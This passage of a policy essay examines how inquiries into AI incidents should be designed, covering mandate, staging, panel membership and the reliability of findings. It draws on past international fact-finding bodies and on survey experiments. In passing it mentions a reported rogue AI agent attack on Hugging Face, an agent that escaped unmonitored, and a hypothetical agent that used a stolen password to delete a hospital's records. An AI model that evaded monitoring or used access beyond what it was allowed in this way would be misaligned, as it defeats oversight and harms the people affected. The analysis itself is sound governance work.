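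| MH17 safety investigation, 2015 | Ukraine, which delegated it | Recommend, but not assign blame | The Dutch Safety Board, with foreign representatives | Recorders, wreckage and some radar data | Not Russia, though the missile's maker agreed it was a Buk | No |
| Joint Investigative Mechanism, 2016–17 | The UN Security Council | Attribute | Three leaders chosen by the UN | The fact-finders' evidence and its own, with few site visits | Most Council members voted to renew it; Russia vetoed | No |
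| MH17 criminal investigation, 2016–23 | Four governments, later five | Attribute | Police and prosecutors from those countries | Intercepts, witnesses and physical evidence | A Dutch court, for three of four suspects; not Russia | No |
| OPCW attribution team, from 2020 | The OPCW's member states | Attribute | OPCW staff | Samples, images and witnesses, without Syria's help | Most states that voted on penalties; not Syria | No |
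| WHO-convened study, 2021 | WHO, on terms agreed with China | Rank explanations and recommend studies | 17 Chinese members and 17 from abroad or from agencies | Mostly results prepared by Chinese researchers | China; WHO's head did not endorse the laboratory finding | In part, by SAGO |
| SAGO, 2025 | WHO | Assess explanations and advise | 27 experts chosen by WHO | Published research and briefings, but no original raw data | 23 of its 27 members | No |
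| METR and Redwood, 2026 | OpenAI, by agreement | Facts about the agents | Three outside researchers | About 1,300 transcripts supplied by OpenAI | OpenAI and the UN panel used it; critics objected to its terms | No |
| UN panel's brief, 2026 | The panel | Interpret, but not prescribe | 40 experts | Apparently only published documents | The UN Secretary-General; critics disputed its framing | No |

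Thirteen well-known inquiries can't show how often any design succeeds, but they suggest that findings are more likely to last when the inquiry has access to the evidence. ICAO and INSAG changed their findings because the Soviet Union had held back evidence. SAGO could not repeat the joint study's conclusion about laboratories because it still had not seen the records. Different members or a broader mandate would have done little to improve any of these reports without also bringing in the missing evidence.

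The table also shows that whether a government accepts an inquiry's findings is a poor guide to whether they are accurate. Soviet experts agreed to the 1986 account of Chernobyl, in which operators were accused of breaking a rule that did not exist. Russia rejected the Dutch account of MH17, which no later evidence has overturned. Readers therefore have to judge separately whether an inquiry was right and whether it helped to end a dispute.

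### Reasons to stop at the facts

Whoever sets up an inquiry has to decide whether investigators should only establish the facts or also assign responsibility and recommend what to do next. A mandate can allow either of these without the other. Air accident investigators, for example, are not allowed to assign blame, but they routinely make recommendations.

Investigators gain access more easily when their mandate is narrow. After 2018, Syria continued to admit the OPCW's fact-finders but refused to deal with the team that named perpetrators. OpenAI let outsiders read more than a thousand transcripts on terms that excluded its training methods and planned fixes. Nobody knows whether it would have agreed to more. Anthropic accepted somewhat broader terms a few weeks later, so investigators may sometimes accept tighter limits than they need to.

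This is a better argument against attribution than against recommendations. A company can ignore a recommendation, perhaps with some embarrassment, but a finding of fault can help someone sue it.

Witnesses may also speak more freely to people who will not judge them, which is part of the reasoning behind the air accident rules. The cases provide little direct evidence for this, because none compares what the same witnesses said under two different mandates. Even if the inquiry itself assigns no blame, an engineer who admits to having switched off a safeguard can still lose her job or face a lawsuit if the published facts identify her. She needs a rule limiting what others may do with her testimony. With such a rule, an inquiry could probably make recommendations without frightening her.

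The third reason is that people who dislike a remedy may start to doubt the facts behind it. *The Legalization of Truth in International Fact-Finding*, by the legal scholar Shiri Krebs (2016), cites work on US Republicans by the psychologists Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay. Three times as many Republicans accepted the evidence on global warming when it came with a free-market solution as when it came with government regulation.

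An AI inquiry that recommends policy could easily give companies a reason to dispute its findings. Suppose investigators find that an agent escaped because nobody was monitoring its network traffic, and they recommend requiring every frontier developer to hold a licence. A company that opposes licences then has a reason to attack the finding about monitoring. If the report had stopped at the finding, the company could have accepted it and opposed licences elsewhere. Something similar happened in 1993, when four governments accepted the facts and analysis of the flight 007 inquiry although some of them disliked its conclusions.

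### Who believes a fact-finding report

Krebs tested whether a verdict changes how people judge the facts reported with it. In three survey experiments, she showed people a short invented report on soldiers who had killed civilians. Within each experiment, everyone read essentially the same account of the event, but the conclusion varied.

The larger American experiment took place in April 2014, with about 2,000 people. They read that a Taliban fighter had killed a US Marine with a bomb in Afghanistan, and that three Marines had chased him into a market and shot him, also killing four unarmed bystanders. Depending on the version, a report attributed to the United Nations, a US military court or a US federal court concluded that the Marines had broken international law, had committed war crimes, or had done neither. Krebs assigned the versions at random, so differences between the groups'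 answers should reflect the versions they read.

On average, people thought a report that accused the Marines was about as fair as one that cleared them. But liberals thought the accusing report was fairer, conservatives preferred the one that cleared the Marines, and moderates showed no preference. Calling the conduct "war crimes" rather than a violation made the report seem only about 5% less fair.

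Krebs expected people to accept an unwelcome finding more readily from an institution they trusted. For example, conservatives who would not believe the UN might believe a military court that accused Marines. She found no significant effect of this kind, but the military court did narrow the gap between liberals and conservatives, from about 26 points to 18 on a 100-point scale when the report accused the Marines, and from about 25 to 14 when it cleared them.

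In an earlier experiment, in December 2013, researchers asked 1,000 Americans what should happen to the Marines. Reading that the Marines had broken the law did not make people more willing to condemn or prosecute them. People were more willing to compensate the victims when the report cleared the Marines. Russia similarly offered to pay over the Dogger Bank incident while denying responsibility.

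In January 2017, Krebs surveyed 1,983 Jewish Israelis about a similar shooting by Israeli soldiers in the West Bank (*Law Wars*, 2020). The survey described a report from either the UN Secretary-General's office or Israel's Ministry of Defense, which said that either four or fourteen unarmed Palestinians had died. This time, one version of the report gave no legal conclusion.

| What the report concluded | Share who believed its facts |
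|---|---|
| The soldiers did not violate international law | 65% |
| No conclusion | 49% |
| The soldiers violated international law | 44% |
| The soldiers committed war crimes | 36% |

The number of dead did not affect belief. Reports that found war crimes made people 22 points angrier on a 100-point scale than reports with no conclusion, but did not make them feel more guilt or empathy.

These figures support leaving out the verdict less strongly than they seem to. Removing a finding of war crimes gained 13 points, but removing the milder finding of a violation gained only five. An inquiry might therefore keep most of its readers by attributing responsibility in plain language. People who saw the version without a conclusion also read that the evidence was too limited and inconclusive to reach one. Some of them may have doubted the facts for that reason, so the experiment did not really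 test a report that states the facts confidently and draws no conclusion.

The source mattered more in Israel than in the United States. The Israeli ministry's reports scored 10 to 12 points higher for believability than identical UN reports, and 17 points higher when there was no legal conclusion. Krebs takes this to mean that Jewish Israelis are most open to unwelcome facts when a trusted national institution reports them without a verdict. That seems reasonable for this group, but Palestinians did not take part, and they might well have trusted a report from the Israeli ministry less.

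Krebs (2018) had already argued in *Designing international fact-finding* that legal judgements provoke the accused side's society into rejecting the facts. The Israeli data fit this argument well, but the American data fit it less well, since many American liberals thought a report was fairer when it accused their own country's soldiers.

Zvobgo and Chaudoin (2022), in *Complementarity and Public Views on Overlapping Domestic and International Courts*, surveyed 10,402 people in five countries. They tested whether people support the International Criminal Court more if told that it acts only when national courts fail. The study measured support for an institution, and people can support a court without believing a particular report.

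None of these experiments involved a company or an AI system. People may feel less loyalty to a developer than to their country's army, in which case they would be less resistant to a finding against the developer. That could change if the report concerned an American AI agent that had damaged a Chinese hospital. The participants were also ordinary citizens reading a summary, whereas officials and company lawyers would read the whole report and know what they might lose because of it.

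### What a factual report leaves open

Choosing an inquiry's questions involves judgement. Wijk and colleagues could ask about the benchmark but not about OpenAI's training, so even if everything they wrote was true, readers might conclude that the benchmark was the main cause.

Tucker and colleagues make a similar complaint about the UN panel choosing this incident for its first brief. McNeil (2026) argues in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It* that the panel can't avoid politics by being "strictly scientific", because deciding what counts as a risk or an opportunity depends on what role one thinks AI should have in society.

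The panel's own words support them to some extent. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's brief *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) suggests that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. Governments use "collective security" to mean their joint response to a threat to peace, so they may well read the statement as a reason to act, even though it is not a recommendation.

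Taken to its limit, this objection would rule out every inquiry, since someone always has to choose the questions. Letting several parties choose them would be more useful. Britain and Russia, for example, agreed on the questions for the Dogger Bank commission. In an AI case, the country where the damage occurred could add its own questions, and investigators could publish any that the developer refused to answer.

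An inquiry that establishes facts without attributing responsibility may also settle little. Suppose investigators establish that an agent used a stolen password to enter a hospital's computers and deleted its appointments. The hospital will want to know who should pay. The developer may blame the customer that deployed the agent, and the customer may blame the hospital for storing the password badly. If the report doesn't assign responsibility, each of them will interpret it in its own favour.

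A harder objection is that the people who have seen the evidence may give the best advice. The investigators at OpenAI discovered how much was missing from their first set of transcripts when they tried to work with it, so they probably know better than anyone what a developer should have ready for the next inquiry. One of them gave her personal view of the attack in Planned Obsolescence the week the report came out, calling it "a major warning shot" and saying she was not speaking for her employer or her fellow investigators. Readers could therefore get her opinion without wondering whether it had shaped the report, at least if they noticed that the two were separate.

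But knowing an incident well doesn't make someone an expert on every remedy. People who have read the transcripts may know exactly which monitor failed but very little about what a licensing law would cost small companies, or whether China would admit foreign inspectors.

This suggests a distinction between narrow technical advice that follows closely from a finding and broader advice about who should bear costs or lose freedom. The Dutch Safety Board gave the first kind when it advised states and airlines about flying over conflict zones. Russia objected mainly to the board's evidence about the missile, so the advice does not seem to have done the board much harm.

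### A report in two stages

A staged inquiry would publish a factual report first and leave recommendations to another body. Krebs suggests a similar arrangement for wars, in which investigators would concentrate on bare facts or on how an organisation worked, and courts or other legal bodies would do the legal analysis, perhaps after the fighting had ended.

*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) also recommends separate bodies, for the more general task of assessing AI's risks. Independent scientists would report every year on the most advanced systems. A UN process that involved governments closely would cover a wider range of subjects and take several years over each report. Pouget and colleagues argue that involving more governments gives a report more political weight but makes it slower and less focused, so a single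 body can't do both jobs well. The two bodies could share advisers or observe each other's meetings, but they warn that closer ties might slow the scientists down or compromise their independence.

After an AI incident, investigators might have three months to publish the facts, how sure they were of each one, and what they had not been able to see. The affected governments would appoint a second body to recommend what to do. This body would have the full evidence and could question the investigators, which would preserve much of what they had learned. If it doubted a factual finding, it would have to return the finding to the investigators with reasons and could not write its own version.

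The Syrian investigations showed that a government may attack the first report to prevent the second, or an ally may veto the second stage. It would help if the second stage began automatically when the first report appeared and no single government could end it, but governments would still have an incentive to attack the facts.

Investigators would also need permission to give urgent warnings at any time. If they discover that an agent still has working passwords for a power company, they can't wait for another body to recommend changing those passwords.

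Staging makes most sense when investigators depend on an invitation, because a company or government may accept a factual inquiry but refuse a broader one. An inquiry that can compel evidence has less need to limit its scope this way, and could reasonably include narrow technical advice in its first report. Even then, it should probably leave the larger political questions to someone else, because a developer forced to hand over its transcripts can still dispute what they show, and will try harder to do so if the same report proposes shutting down its business.

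### Neutral, mixed and party-appointed members

A neutral inquiry has no members from either side of the dispute. In a party-appointed inquiry, the parties choose the members or supply them from their own staff. A mixed inquiry combines members from the parties with neutral ones.

Neutral members, like those of the *Red Crusader* commission, have no government or employer to protect in the dispute, which is a large advantage. But the accused side may not trust anyone who has seen the evidence. The Israeli experiment suggests this could matter a lot, although the American one suggests it may not. Neutral experts on frontier AI are also hard to find, since many people who understand these systems have worked for a developer or rely on one for access.

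At the other extreme, each party runs its own investigation. In October 2015, an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, run by the charity Médecins Sans Frontières, killing 42 people. The charity, the US military, NATO and the UN mission in Afghanistan each produced a report. According to Krebs, their accounts differed even on how long the attack lasted. The charity and the UN mission said about an hour, and the US military said thirty minutes.

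Krebs uses Kunduz to argue that legal language makes disputes worse. The UN mission did raise the possibility of a war crime, which the US military rejected. But the length of the attack is a question of fact. The UN mission also said it could not reach firmer conclusions because the US military had not cooperated. One inquiry with access to both the gunship's records and the hospital's account of its calls for help might have settled how long the attack lasted, whether or not it used legal language.

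Putting the parties on one panel doesn't solve the problem if they have to agree on every sentence, because readers can't tell which statements the members believe and which are compromises. This happened with the WHO-convened study.

The Dogger Bank commission handled this better, because its British and Russian members could dissent but could not block the majority. Its arrangement seems the best of the three for an AI incident involving two governments. Each government could appoint one member, and members from other countries would hold the majority. The developer's engineers could explain the system without having a vote.

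The main drawback would be the risk to secrecy. A developer and its government would not want a rival state's appointee to examine a model that is good at hacking. The panel could let that person read the transcripts and leave any work on the model itself to the neutral members, but then the rival's appointee would have to accept some of the evidence without checking it.

### Illustration: how much a clearance is worth

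A simple calculation shows how access to evidence affects the value of a finding. The numbers are hypothetical and do not estimate the reliability of any real inquiry.

In a hypothetical set of 200 incidents, the developer was at fault in 100. Inquiries clear 90 of the 100 developers that were not at fault and 10 of the 100 that were, so 10 of the 100 clearances are wrong. For a reader who knows only that an inquiry cleared a developer, the chance that the developer was at fault falls from 50% to 10%.

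Now suppose the developer chooses the evidence. A developer that was at fault can leave out the worst transcripts, so the inquiry clears 60 of those 100. It still clears 90 of the others. There are now 150 clearances, of which 60 are wrong, and the chance of fault after a clearance is 40%. In terms of probabilities:

(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.4

The reader started at 50% and has learned very little, although the investigators may be just as honest and skilled as before.

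A finding of fault loses much less reliability when the developer chooses the evidence. With full evidence, the inquiry blames 90 developers correctly and 10 wrongly, so 90% of these findings are right. When the developer chooses the evidence, the inquiry blames 40 correctly and 10 wrongly, so 80% are right. Criticism of a developer that selected the evidence is therefore much more reliable than praise.

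The effect of a clearance also depends on what a government believed beforehand. A government that thought the developer was 80% likely to be at fault should still put the chance at 31% after a clearance based on full evidence, and at 73% if the developer chose the evidence. Krebs explains people's rejection of unwelcome reports mainly by loyalty and anger, and she may be right about most of it, but a reader who was already suspicious can also have good reasons to remain unconvinced.

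Adding a member from a rival government may help, depending on whether the members' errors are independent. Errors are independent if one member getting a case wrong doesn't make the other more likely to get it wrong. Suppose each member alone is as reliable as the inquiry with full evidence. If their errors are independent, both will clear a developer that was at fault only 1 time in 100 (10% of 10%), and both will clear a developer that was not at fault 81 times in 100. If both clear a developer, the chance that it was at fault is 1 in 82.

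| Who clears the developer | At fault but cleared, out of 100 | Not at fault and cleared, out of 100 | Chance of fault after clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One member, full evidence | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| Two members with independent errors | 1 | 81 | About 1% |
| Two members who share half their errors | 5 | 85 | About 6% |
| Two members who make the same errors | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| Two members misled by the same selected evidence | 60 | 90 | 40% |

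Rival panel members are less likely to make the same errors because they don't usually share an employer or a loyalty. But if they read only the transcripts that a developer selected, the same omissions can mislead them all. A Chinese expert on a panel that sees only what an American company selected would add much less than the expert's nationality suggests.

The same caution applies when two reports agree. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) covered both OpenAI's own account of the attack and the outside investigation. The two reports shared evidence, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between two independent reports would be.

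A member's agreement that a developer was not at fault can be more valuable if the member is biased against the developer. Suppose a suspicious member from a rival government clears only 60 of 100 developers that were not at fault and 2 of 100 that were. A developer she clears then has about a 3% chance of being at fault. If a member who favours the developer clears 98 of the first group and 60 of the second, that chance is about 38%. The suspicious member fails to clear more innocent developers than a neutral member would, but a hostile government has good reason to believe her when she does clear one.

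An inquiry can protect this independence through its procedures. Members could write down their conclusions separately before discussing the case, and publish them with the final report. They could also obtain some evidence that the developer never handled, such as logs from the server its agent attacked.
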